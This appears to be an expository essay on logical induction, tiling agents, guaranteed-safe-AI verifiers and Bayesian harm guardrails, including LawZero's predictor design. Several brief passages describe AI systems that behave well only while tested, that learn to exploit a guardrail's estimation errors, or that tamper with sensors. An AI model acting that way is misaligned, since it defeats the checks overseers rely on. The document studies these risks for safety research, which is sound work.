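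Each day's computation also takes longer than the last. If TradingFirm's formula mentions only ten sentences, and MarketMaker tries prices in steps of one cent, MarketMaker has about 10^20 combinations of prices to search. For each one, it may have to check 1,024 combinations of true and false. The paper gives no running time for the algorithm, because the running time depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries prices. Garrabrant and colleagues chose their definitions to make the theory clear rather than the program fast, and they describe its running time as "abysmal".

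One could speed up the algorithm by protecting the market against fewer traders. The construction doesn't depend on polynomial time, and limiting traders to n² steps, for example, would give a faster but less capable reasoner. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, an online post, calls the choice of polynomial time "rather arbitrary" and shows that it matters less than one might expect, because the prices of an ordinary logical inductor also withstand exponential-time traders if one looks only at certain days, spaced further and further apart. There must be some trade-off between how long each day's computation takes and how many days the prices need to settle, but the paper leaves the details open.

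Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which considers every hypothesis a computer could represent and gives more weight to simple ones. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but its approach of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in machine learning. The researchers hope logical induction will influence practical methods in a similar way, and suggest that someone could test a small version with a limited subject, simple traders and approximate prices. MIRI liked to cite Shannon's ideal chess player, which was related to practical chess programs in the same way.

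The price of a provable sentence always approaches $1, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute in general how long this will take, however fast the computer. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were provable. One could then find out whether PA proves a given sentence by running two searches side by side. One would look for a proof, and the other would try smaller and smaller margins, looking for a day after the named one when the price is outside the margin. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the price converges to a value below $1, so the second search succeeds once the margin is small enough. But no program can decide which sentences PA proves, so no program can name such days for every sentence and margin.

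Someone who reads a price of 99% on day 1,000 has no general way to tell whether the price has settled. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers had suspected the same problem with inductive coherence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) mentions that the theory also sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited resources can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation such a reasoner will need for a given task.

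## What logical inductors guarantee and what they do not

The logical induction criterion is stated only in terms of traders and their profits, but Garrabrant and colleagues derive dozens of theorems from it about what a reasoner will come to believe. They mostly prove these theorems by contradiction. They suppose that the prices lack some good property, then describe a polynomial-time trader that would exploit the market as a result. No such trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the prices must have the property.

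Most of the theorems concern lists of statements that a program can write quickly, like those in the definition of inductive coherence. The program can write the nth statement, φ_n, in polynomial time, but finding out whether φ_n is true may be very hard. The theorems describe how P_n(φ_n), the price of the nth statement on day n, behaves as n grows.

### Learning theorems before anyone proves them

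The provability induction theorem applies to any list of statements that can be generated quickly. P_n(φ_n) approaches 1 if the reasoner's theory, such as PA, can prove every statement on the list, and 0 if the theory can refute every one.

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this in general. PA can still prove "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" for each particular n, because a record of the program's run is a proof. The runs may become so long that the nth proof arrives long after day n. The theorem still applies because the statements are easy to write down, so for large n the reasoner is nearly certain of the nth statement by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

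To prove the theorem, suppose that P_n(φ_n) were 95 cents or less on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share on the first such day, wait for the proof, gain at least 5 cents, and repeat on the next such day. It would hold only one unproved share at a time, so its net loss could never exceed $1, while its gains would grow without limit, and it would therefore exploit the market. The same argument works for any price below $1, so the price must approach $1.

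The full proof needs two adjustments. First, trades must change smoothly with prices, so the trader buys a whole share at 95 cents or less, nothing at 97.5 cents or more, and a fraction in between. Second, the trader must be fast, and checking whether a proof has appeared could take too long, so it spends a limited time on each check. As a result, it sometimes detects a payoff late, which delays its next purchase but loses it no money.

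This trader can wait arbitrarily long before buying. If one proof takes a million days to arrive, the trader buys nothing for a million days, and the argument sets no limit on how many statements are mispriced in the meantime. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a cleverer trader would profit sooner, but the theorem gives no date by which the prices must be right.

Logical inductors are also inductively coherent, so the prices of "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" add up to nearly 1 by day n. A stronger theorem covers more complicated relationships. If exactly three statements in every group of seven are true, and it is hard to tell which, the seven prices will add up to about 3, though individual prices may rise and fall as the reasoner learns more. The three true statements will not necessarily have the highest prices.

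### Unpredictable digits and calibration

Garrabrant and colleagues use a list whose nth statement is that a certain digit of pi is a 7. The position of that digit grows so quickly with n that no one could compute the digit by day n. They call a list pseudorandom with frequency p if the fraction of true statements approaches p in every infinite selection that a quick rule could make from it, even a rule that uses the market's prices. For such a list, P_n(φ_n), the probability the reasoner gives the nth statement on day n, approaches p. If these digits of pi are pseudorandom in this sense, the reasoner learns to give each statement a probability of about 10%. Once it has had time to compute a digit, it moves that statement's probability to 0 or 1.

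A trader enforces this too. If the price were 8 cents infinitely often, the trader could buy each time, win on a tenth of its shares, and make an average of 2 cents a share.

The 10% figure depends on the assumption that the digits are unpredictable. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) write in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that, as far as they know, nobody has established whether one can guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps. If someone found a quick method, 10% would no longer be the right answer, and traders using that method would push the prices away from 10%.

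Another theorem, recurring calibration, concerns statements that PA can settle. Suppose that infinitely many statements on a quickly written list have a price between 79% and 81% on their own day. If the fraction of these that are true approaches a limit, the limit lies between 79% and 81%. If the fraction never settles, it still comes back, again and again, as close as one likes to some value in that range. (The exact theorem gives prices near the edges of the range only partial weight.)

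The fraction can be far from the stated probability in between. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list that comes in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 statements and so on. All the statements in a cluster are equivalent, and each is true if a particular remote digit of pi is even. A reasoner that can't predict these digits should give every statement 50%, and a stronger version of the theorem about pseudorandom lists shows that a logical inductor learns to do this. But each new cluster makes up about 90% of all the statements so far, so at least 90% of them are true after a true cluster and at most 10% after a false one. The fraction is therefore far from 50% on almost every day, even though the reasoner's probabilities are right.

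Safety claims could easily come in clusters that share an assumption. For example, a thousand claims about one program may all depend on the same library function, just as Gasarch's failed conjectures all depended on nobody having found a better algorithm.

Calibration is also easy to fake. A reasoner whose 80% predictions come true too rarely can improve its record by giving 80% to some statements it knows are true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger property. If a fast rule selects infinitely many statements, the average amount by which their prices are too high or too low cannot settle at any value other than zero. On lists like the clusters, this average may never settle. It settles at zero if the selected statements are far enough apart for a fast program to find out whether each one was true before the reasoner has to price the next.

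### Beliefs about its own theory and its own prices

PA cannot prove its own consistency, but a logical inductor that learns from PA's theorems can come close to believing it. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "no proof of a contradiction from PA has f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches 1 as n increases. The same inductor's probabilities also approach 1 for the corresponding statements about stronger theories, including ZFC if ZFC is consistent.

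An algorithm that assumed every theory was consistent until someone found a contradiction would do this too, but a logical inductor also learns to reject inconsistent theories. Given a list of such theories that can be generated quickly, it becomes nearly certain by day n that the nth theory is inconsistent, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to find.

A logical inductor's price for "PA is consistent", meaning that no proof of any length in PA reaches a contradiction, approaches a value below 1. Suppose instead that the price of "PA is inconsistent" approached zero. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, spending less than $1 in total. PA cannot refute "PA is inconsistent", so there are always worlds consistent with the proofs so far in which every share is worth $1. The trader's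 wealth grows without limit in those worlds, so the trader exploits the market even though the shares may never pay out.

The reasoner also stays unsure about a program that never stops if PA cannot prove that it never stops, but it learns not to expect such a program to stop within f(n) steps. Failing to meet Gaifman's requirement therefore matters less to an engineer, since few engineers need to know what a program will do more than a century from now.

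A logical inductor also learns to describe its own prices accurately. If the price P_n(φ_n) is clearly between two numbers, the inductor becomes nearly certain on day n that it is, and if the price is clearly outside them, the inductor becomes nearly certain that it is outside. The margin that counts as "clearly" can shrink towards zero as n grows. The 2013 scheme had this kind of self-knowledge from the start, but no program could compute that scheme.

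Let φ_n be the liar sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P_n(φ_n), a logical inductor's price for φ_n on day n, approaches 80 cents as n grows, and the same holds for any other threshold strictly between $0 and $1. The price gets so close to 80 cents that no fast trader can predict which side it will be on. After day n, anyone who computes the price precisely enough can settle the sentence.

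### Trust in its own later beliefs

A reasoner that expects to change its mind in a particular direction should change it now, and logical inductors learn to do this. The probability an inductor assigns to a statement today approaches the probability it expects, on average, to assign on a chosen later day.

The self-trust theorem goes further. Let S be the nth statement on a quickly written list, and let "endorsed" mean that the reasoner's price for S on the later day is above 95%. On day n, roughly speaking,

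price("S is true and endorsed") ≥ 0.95 × price("S is endorsed") − error,

where the error approaches zero as n grows. For example, if the reasoner gives a 40% chance that it will later endorse S, it must already give at least 38%, less the error, to S being both endorsed and true. So if it learned that it was going to endorse S, it would give S a probability of about 95% or more, even if S looks unlikely today.

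In the exact theorem, endorsement has no weight when the later price is 95% and gains weight gradually as the price rises through a narrow band above that. A sharp cutoff would cause trouble with liar sentences such as "my later price for this sentence will be below 50%". If the later price turns out to be 50% or more, the sentence is false, so a reasoner that learned the price was in that range should give the sentence a probability near 0, as a logical inductor does. A rule to trust every later price of 50% or more would therefore be wrong. In their shorter paper, Garrabrant and colleagues accordingly call the sharp version not quite desirable and point out that logical inductors do not satisfy it.

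The error term matters most for unlikely events. If the reasoner gives only a 0.1% chance to endorsing S later and the error is 1%, the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem allows any probability for S given that endorsement. The 2013 scheme had a similar gap, since an agent that was certain not to choose an option could believe almost anything about what would happen if it did.

### Why 95% on day n supports no safety claim

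Suppose that on day 1,000 a logical inductor assigns a probability of 95% to "this controller will keep the gate shut throughout the simulated flood". None of the theorems would justify an engineer in concluding that the risk of failure is at most 5%.

One theorem shows that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if someone changes all its prices on finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to zero on day 23. Someone could equally set the price of every safety claim to 95% on day 1,000 without looking at the controller, so the criterion guarantees nothing about prices on that day.

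The engineer could instead look at the 2016 algorithm, which does not choose prices in this way and limits what each trader can win. If the trader that waits for proofs were tenth on the algorithm's list, it could win at most $6,144, which would let it profit from up to 122,880 wrong prices at 5 cents each. This limits how many errors there can be but not when they happen, and no program can work out those dates in general.

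Calibration does not help either, because it concerns the fraction of true statements on an infinite list. The statement about the gate might appear on a list of claims about this controller, another about floods and another about all programs of the same length, and that fraction could be different for each list. The theorems about unbiased prices guarantee that prices have no lasting average error on any list that can be selected quickly, once the fraction of true statements on it has settled. They do not show which list matters for this gate or that day 1,000 is late enough.

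An engineer could check how often the reasoner's earlier 95% predictions came true. If 9,500 out of 10,000 did, that would be good evidence, but it would come from the track record, and the engineer could use it in the same way if a person or a neural network had made the predictions. The usual cautions about track records would apply, including the one about clusters.

### From beliefs to decisions

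A logical inductor assigns probabilities but does not choose actions, or even which questions to spend computation on. Someone who wanted its probability for Goldbach's conjecture could not direct it to spend more computation on that question.

Using a logical inductor's probabilities to make decisions raises a further problem. An agent that compares actions A and B must consider what would happen if it chose B. If its program will in fact choose A, then choosing B is logically impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to asking what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. In 1993, a mathematician could have answered that certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, the strictly logical answer has been that everything would follow, including 1=2. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a logical inductor to give sensible answers while a question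 is still open, but they have no theorem that guarantees it.

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this problem by having the agent learn from its rewards. In each round, the agent sees a set of options, estimates the reward it will get, chooses an option and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent also considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option in every round and promises a certain reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions:

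- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have a reason for rejecting it. It must have followed the hypothesis in some rounds and received less than promised, by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in every round the agent can take either a fixed payment x, which varies from round to round, or the value of a remote binary digit of pi. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises exactly x. The payment always matches that promise, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than ½. If the digits are unpredictable, their average value exceeds that promise, so the agent's estimate must also approach at least ½. The agent must then earn that much, which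 it can do only by taking the digit when x is below ½ and the payment when x is above ½, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

The method also handles a choice that defeats a logically omniscient agent. Option one is worth ½. Option two is worth 1 if the agent's program chooses option one, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew both values would know which option it was going to choose and would always choose the other, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent finds that option two is worth 0 whenever it chooses it, and learns to choose option one.

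Oesterheld and colleagues write that no theory can give the right odds for a bet on Goldbach's conjecture, so they settle for agents that learn to choose well in the limit. Their agents also care only about the reward in the current round, which makes the theory a poor fit for choosing a successor, because all the important consequences of that choice come later. An agent that learns by testing hypotheses must also be able to survive the tests. It can lose a thousand bets on digits of pi, but a controller can't let a town flood repeatedly to learn which successors are reliable.

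### Whether self-trust removes the Löbian obstacle

The controller of the dam could not approve its successor because it needed the sentence "if T proves S, then S", which Löb's theorem prevented it from proving. The self-trust theorem provides a substitute. Suppose that the successor is the same logical inductor on a later day, and that it opens the gate only if it assigns a probability above 99% to "opening the gate is safe". Apart from the errors and rare events that the theorem allows for, the controller can conclude today that if the successor opens the gate, doing so is at least about 99% likely to be safe, even without knowing what the successor will have learned by then. A computable reasoner can trust its successor in this way without contradiction.

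The substitute is weaker than the original in ways that matter for a dam. If the successor opens the gate on 1,000 occasions with a 1% risk each time, the guarantee is compatible with ten floods. Yudkowsky wanted proofs about self-modification to avoid a new chance of error at every step. The guarantee is also weakest for actions that the controller thinks its successor is very unlikely to take, such as opening every gate at once, and these may be the ones people most want to rule out. The theorem also covers only beliefs, so a successor could have accurate beliefs about flooding and use them to flood the town.

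The theorem also covers only the reasoner's own later prices. A new program with a different design is a separate reasoner, so the agent would have to judge it in some other way. The survey *Math for AI safety* describes a case where proof is enough. Its example, FairBot, is a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove in PA that the other will cooperate with it. Let C be the statement that two FairBots cooperate. PA can prove "if PA proves C, then C", because each FairBot would find the proof and act on it. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves C, and the two programs cooperate. Löb's theorem helps here because the programs make the implication true by acting on the proof, whereas a proof that opening the gate is safe does not make it safe. The survey suggests that an agent without a proof could use a logical inductor's price for "the other program will cooperate". The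 agent would then have a probability, but no reason to trust it on the day it is needed.

Abram Demski has continued to work on tiling agents. *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of the project, identifies self-trust as the main bottleneck in preventing harmful self-modification. In one result, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport show that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it judges every choice by its original beliefs, without updating them on what it has since observed. The proof assumes that the agent has coherent beliefs and is logically omniscient, so it does not cover the limited reasoners that logical induction was meant to describe.

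*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is an attempt to fill this gap. According to its abstract, the proof uses omniscience in four places, and a single condition on a logical inductor can replace all four. This allows one of the theorem's other assumptions to hold only approximately, with an error whose long-run average approaches zero. This is real progress on the mathematics, but a low average doesn't rule out rare disasters. An agent that made a serious mistake on days 1, 10, 100 and so on would make only seven in the first million days, and its average error would approach zero.

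Demski's more recent work is closer to the situation of AI companies. *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, describes a new model with two logical inductors, one representing the scientific and philosophical progress of humans and the other the progress of AI. The question is when the first should trust the second. The 2016 theorem does not answer this because it is about one inductor at two times. One could rely on the AI's record, as Hardy relied on Ramanujan's and as Christiano expected practical agents to do, but in another MATS profile Demski warns that intelligent agents can break empirical patterns that would otherwise be reliable. Demski wants people to keep track of the assumptions in every safety argument, but does not ask for a proof of absolute safety from no assumptions, which is impossible.

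### Whether any of this matters for real systems

The inventors of logical induction themselves doubt its relevance, calling their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* treats the theory's missing limits and estimates as work still to be done. A theory that supplied them could predict the results of some machine-learning experiments without anyone running them, which logical induction does not do.

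Garrabrant and colleagues reply by comparing logical induction to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which proved useful although no computer can run it. They also prove that, in the limit, a logical inductor gives every sequence of observations at least some fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's method gives it. The reverse is not true, mainly because a logical inductor gives a positive probability to all the axioms of PA being true together, which Solomonoff's method cannot do. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that designers will be able to relate practical systems to an ideal they understand, as some methods for training neural networks already relate to Bayesian inference. Economists and game theorists could also use logical inductors in place of the omniscient reasoners in their models.

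This is a good answer to the charge that an impractical theory must be useless, but it is weaker for someone who has to rely on a system's output, because Solomonoff's theory does not show that tomorrow's weather forecast is right either. Forecasters give people reason to trust their forecasts by testing particular methods on particular data. Garrabrant and colleagues left the corresponding test for logical induction to others.

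## What a numerical guarantee means in guaranteed safe AI

Logical induction gives no upper bound on the probability that a particular controller will fail tomorrow. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers of dangerous AI systems should have to provide one, as builders of aircraft and nuclear power plants already do. They compare AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within ten years when built in the 1870s. A better theory of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

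Tests can produce a number too. If a self-driving car covers a million miles and its test driver never has to step in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But this estimate holds only while driving conditions stay as they were during the test. Other drivers, once used to self-driving cars, may become more aggressive around them. A capable AI system might also recognize a test and behave well only until it ends. Dalrymple and his co-authors therefore want to calculate the risk from an explicit description of the system's surroundings.

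### The parts of a guarantee

That description is the world model, which gives the effects of the system's actions in mathematical form. For the dam controller, it might contain the chance of heavy rain each day and the river level that results from each gate position. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, such as "the town stays dry for a year". The verifier is the procedure that checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and issues the guarantee. It can check the whole system in advance or check each action before it takes effect. Either way, nobody has to understand how the AI system arrived at its behaviour.

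An appendix to the 2024 paper defines this more exactly. A policy π gives the probability of each action after any history of observations and actions. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of one or more probability distributions over what happens next. The specification is a function ψ that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. For the dam, ψ(π, m) could be the probability, in model m, that policy π keeps the town dry. The verifier calculates this number or gives a range for it. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's answer falls within a permitted range, such as above 0.999.

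Once π, m and ψ are fixed, ψ(π, m) is a definite number, just as the 87,653rd digit of pi is. It may still be very hard to calculate.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow three kinds of guarantee. The first is a proof that the system always meets the specification in the world model. The second is a sound upper bound on the probability that the system violates the specification in that model. Where neither is feasible, they also accept an estimate of such a bound that converges on the right value as the verifier gets more computing time.

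"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. The lowest levels are ordinary tests, followed by automated searches for inputs that make the system fail. A verifier at level 6 would eventually cover every possible input if it ran forever, and one at level 7 would also start with the inputs it rates most likely to cause failure. Level 8 adds a formula for how much the verifier has left to cover at any moment. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, such as a proof that it is zero, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read.

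Strong guarantees, they write, need level 8 or higher. An estimate that only converges in the limit therefore meets their definition but is not strong by their own scale. Someone who reads such an estimate after a week of computing is in the same position as someone who reads a logical inductor's price on day 1,000. The appendix does require the ranges from a verifier that never finishes to be nested. (As printed, the condition has them growing with time, which must be a slip, because the estimates are supposed to become more accurate.)

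### Where the probability comes from

Suppose a verifier reports that the chance of a flood this year is at most 1 in 1,000. The number could describe chance within the world model. Perhaps the controller keeps the town dry unless it rains heavily for ten days in a row, which the model gives a chance of 1 in 1,000. To lower this risk, the engineers would have to change the system, for example by having the controller keep the reservoir emptier in autumn, because more computing would not help.

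It could also reflect doubt about which world model is right. The rainfall records may be too short to distinguish a mild climate from one with rare but violent storms. Engineers can give each model a probability and update it as more data arrive, or they can give no probabilities and require the system to be safe in every model on a list. The second approach deals with Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for uncertainty that people can't reasonably express as a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it for human behaviour. A model that predicted people accurately would itself be a very advanced AI system, but engineers may be able to list what a person might do and check that the system is safe in each case.

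Finally, the verifier may have only approximated the answer. If the model is too complicated for an exact calculation, the verifier can simulate 3,000 separate years and count the floods. If it finds none, the flood risk in the model is probably below 1 in 1,000 per year, because a higher risk would leave less than a 5% chance of 3,000 years without a flood. The exact risk in the model is already determined by π, m and ψ, so more computation would reduce the remaining doubt without new observations of the river. This doubt is logical uncertainty, whereas the other two kinds are empirical.

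Some tasks involve hardly any empirical uncertainty. One example in the 2024 paper is an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification is that the new program does the same as the old one and has no security holes of certain kinds. The world model covers little more than the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. The highest level on the paper's scale for world models uses no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world, which would be impossible for a task like keeping a town dry.

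### A proved probability and the probability of an unproved claim

Two engineers might both report a figure of 1 in 1,000 and mean different things. The first has proved that, in a model with random rain, the chance of a flood is at most 1 in 1,000. The probability is part of the statement she proved, and it comes from the randomness of the rain in the model. If the proof is correct, she has no doubt about the statement itself.

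The second engineer uses a model with no randomness, in which the weather for the whole year is given. The controller either floods the town in this model or does not, so the probability of a flood is 0 or 1. He hasn't been able to finish the calculation, but on the evidence so far he gives a 99.9% probability to "the town stays dry". This figure describes his ignorance of what a program will do, so a logically omniscient reasoner, who would already know the result, could not share it.

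The difference would show if a thousand towns installed the system. With the first engineer's figure, we would expect about one flood at most if each town's weather were independent. With the second engineer's figure, if every town had the same program and modelled weather, either all would flood or none would.

The two kinds of probability can also occur together. Suppose someone is 95% sure that the flood risk in a model is below 1 in 1,000, and can say nothing about the risk if that bound is false. The overall risk could then be as high as 5.1%, nearly all of it from the 5% chance that the bound is false. A proved bound of 1 in 1,000 is therefore much stronger than the same bound at 95% confidence.

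The first two forms of guarantee in the 2024 framework are proved statements, and any probabilities in them describe the modelled world. The third leaves open a question about a calculation the verifier has not finished. Heuristic estimators, which estimate mathematical quantities from incomplete arguments, also address that question.

### A harm bound when nobody knows the right model

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) address uncertainty about which model is right. They want a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action an AI system proposes and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

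They picture a committee of wise people who each have a theory of the world. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates, it may approve a disastrous action because the other estimates outweigh that of the one member who understands the danger. Following the most worried member would be safe, but then a single far-fetched theory could block every action. The guardrail therefore follows the most worried member whose theory is still plausible given the data.

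Suppose three models remain. Each has a posterior probability, which is its probability after updating on the data by Bayes' theorem, and each gives its own probability that the proposed action will cause harm.

| Model | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The products add up to an average risk of 0.0144, more than half of which comes from model C, even though its posterior is only 1%. If the limit is 0.02, a guardrail that uses the average allows the action. A guardrail that uses the worst case among A and B gets 0.05 and blocks the action. If it also includes C, the worst case is 0.9.

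Bengio and colleagues prove two theorems about which models such a guardrail should consider. The first assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the models can be listed and all differ from each other, and that the true one is among them with a prior probability above zero. As data accumulate, the true model's posterior then approaches 1, and from some point on it is always the highest. After that point, picking the model with the largest product of posterior and harm probability gives a harm probability at least as high as the true model's. In the example, this rule picks model C and gives a bound of 0.9.

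To prove this, let the true theory have posterior p* and harm probability h*, and let the chosen theory have p and h. The chosen theory has the largest product, so p × h is at least p* × h*. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, p* is at least p, so p* × h is at least p × h. Hence p* × h is at least p* × h*, so h is at least h*.

The theorem doesn't specify when the true theory becomes the most probable, and someone who doesn't know which theory is true can't tell when this has happened. Bengio and his co-authors point out that further assumptions about the theories would give a rate of convergence. A harder problem is that an agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it observes later.

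The second theorem does not assume independence. For any small number δ, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. The proof uses 1 divided by that posterior, which does not rise on average if the theory is true. A stock whose price behaved this way would give its holders no expected profit. If it had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, someone could buy at the start, sell once it had risen that far, and expect a profit.

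The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept. When it is, the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability of harm under any kept theory.

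In the example, model B has 0.09 of the 0.99 that A and B have together, or about 9.1%, and C has 1% of the total. Suppose each model had a prior of one third. For 95% confidence, α can be just under 1.67%, so the guardrail drops C and the bound is 0.05. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.33%, so the guardrail keeps C and the bound rises to 0.9, which is 18 times as high.

The 95% is the chance that the true world never produces data so misleading that the guardrail drops the true theory. It does not measure the chance of harm or uncertainty about a calculation. To choose α, the designers need to know how small the true theory's prior might be. With a million equally probable theories, 95% confidence requires an α below 1 in 20 million, so a theory with almost no support in the data could still block an action.

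### What happened in the experiments

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. A hidden string of ten binary digits determined each arm's average payment, so there were 1,024 possibilities, all equally probable at the start. Individual payments varied randomly around the arm's average. The agent learned from the payments it received and tended to choose the arms that seemed to pay best. To imitate a conflict between profit and safety, the machine exploded and the game ended if a single payment exceeded a threshold. A game lasted at most 25 rounds, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail.

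For comparison, one guardrail used the true probability of an explosion, which would not be available in practice. With a strict limit on the risk of each action, there were almost no explosions, but with a limit of 10% there were many. Risk accumulates over repeated actions. If every action had a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 rounds would be about 93%.

The guardrail from the second theorem depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. It blocked almost every action when α was close to 0, so the agent was safe but earned very little. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. The true string had a prior of 1 in 1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below that, where the guardrail is very cautious. For 95%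 confidence, α would have to be below about 0.00005.

For larger values of α, the estimated risk was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem promised, but most of those cases involved fairly safe actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk. A guardrail can therefore have a good overall record and still make errors on the actions it is meant to stop. Logical inductors' guarantees about average error have the same weakness.

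The method has a clearer advantage when someone might tamper with the evidence. Suppose one theory says that a signal means "harm has occurred" and another says that it means "the sensor has recorded harm". While the sensor works, the two theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can then block even the first attempt to tamper. A system that acted only on its most probable theory might choose the wrong one.

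All of these bounds still depend on the true theory being on the list. Bengio and his co-authors consider a fair coin and a reasoner with only two theories, for example that the coin lands heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time. The reasoner's posterior never settles. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the reasoner gives odds of more than 4,700 to 1 in favour of 70%, and a later run of tails can make the reasoner just as sure of 30%. In other cases where the true theory is missing, the posterior often settles on the theories that fit the data best, but those theories can still be wrong about a rare kind of harm.

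The paper also lists unsolved practical problems. Exact posteriors are usually too hard to compute, so a neural network would have to estimate them. The guardrail must also search for the most worrying plausible theory before each action. The estimates will contain errors, and an agent might learn to propose actions that exploit them. These errors bring back the verifier's own uncertainty, which the theorems leave out because they assume exact posteriors.

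### If the world model is wrong

A harm bound is only as reliable as the world model it depends on. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a strong version of this objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, even in principle.

They reply that the calculation can include the model's own unreliability. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This is correct, but the resulting guarantee can be weak. If ε is 1 in 1,000 and the system runs for 1,000 steps, the guarantee is about 37%, the same figure as for a thousand risky self-modifications. A 99% guarantee over the same 1,000 steps would require an ε of about 1 in 100,000. A proof in the model can't establish ε, which depends on how often reality departs from the model, so ε has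 to come from observation and judgment.

They also argue that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require that sufficiently accurate world models be possible. But a model good enough for an attacker may not be good enough for a guarantee, because the attacker's model has to be accurate only along one route to its goal, while a guarantee needs a model that covers every route to harm. The attacker's model might also be a neural network that nobody else can read, and the 2024 paper ranks such world models near the bottom of its scale.

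Their last reply is that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. Regulators can then examine them, as they do in other dangerous industries. For example, someone who disputes the flood risk can point to the rainfall figures they think are wrong. This is a good reason to write down a world model, but the resulting number can still be wrong.

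Some precautions help when the model fails. A monitor can compare the system's observations with the model's predictions and hand control to a simple backup if they disagree. Engineers can also approve the system for a week at a time instead of indefinitely. Neither precaution helps if no sign of the error appears before the flood.

The specification can also be wrong. Harm is hard to define, and a measure that normally tracks it may stop tracking it once a powerful system optimizes against the measure. Dalrymple and his co-authors suggest using several specifications or a probability distribution over them. The probabilities in such a distribution, like the model's reliability, would have to come from outside the proof.

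### LawZero's predictor

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of both 2024 papers, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI (Booth, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*, 2025). Such a system predicts what will happen but has no goals of its own. In July 2026, LawZero published a mathematical argument for the system's safety, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

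The design separates "someone wrote that X" from "X" in the training data, so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training rewards the predictor for approaching the posterior probabilities that Bayes' theorem assigns given the data, and never for the effects of its answers. A guardrail then uses the predictor's estimates to withhold any answer that would raise the probability of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answer.

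This design involves logical uncertainty. The prior and the data determine the posterior, so "the posterior probability of this harm is below 1%" is a mathematical statement that is either true or false, but a computer may be unable to settle it in the time available. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to give probabilities to such statements too, and they attribute any value between 0 and 1 to limited computing. The guardrail can then leave a margin for the predictor's error. Bengio and colleagues assume that the predictor's answers converge on the posterior for nearly all the questions it will face, but they do not say how much computing this takes.

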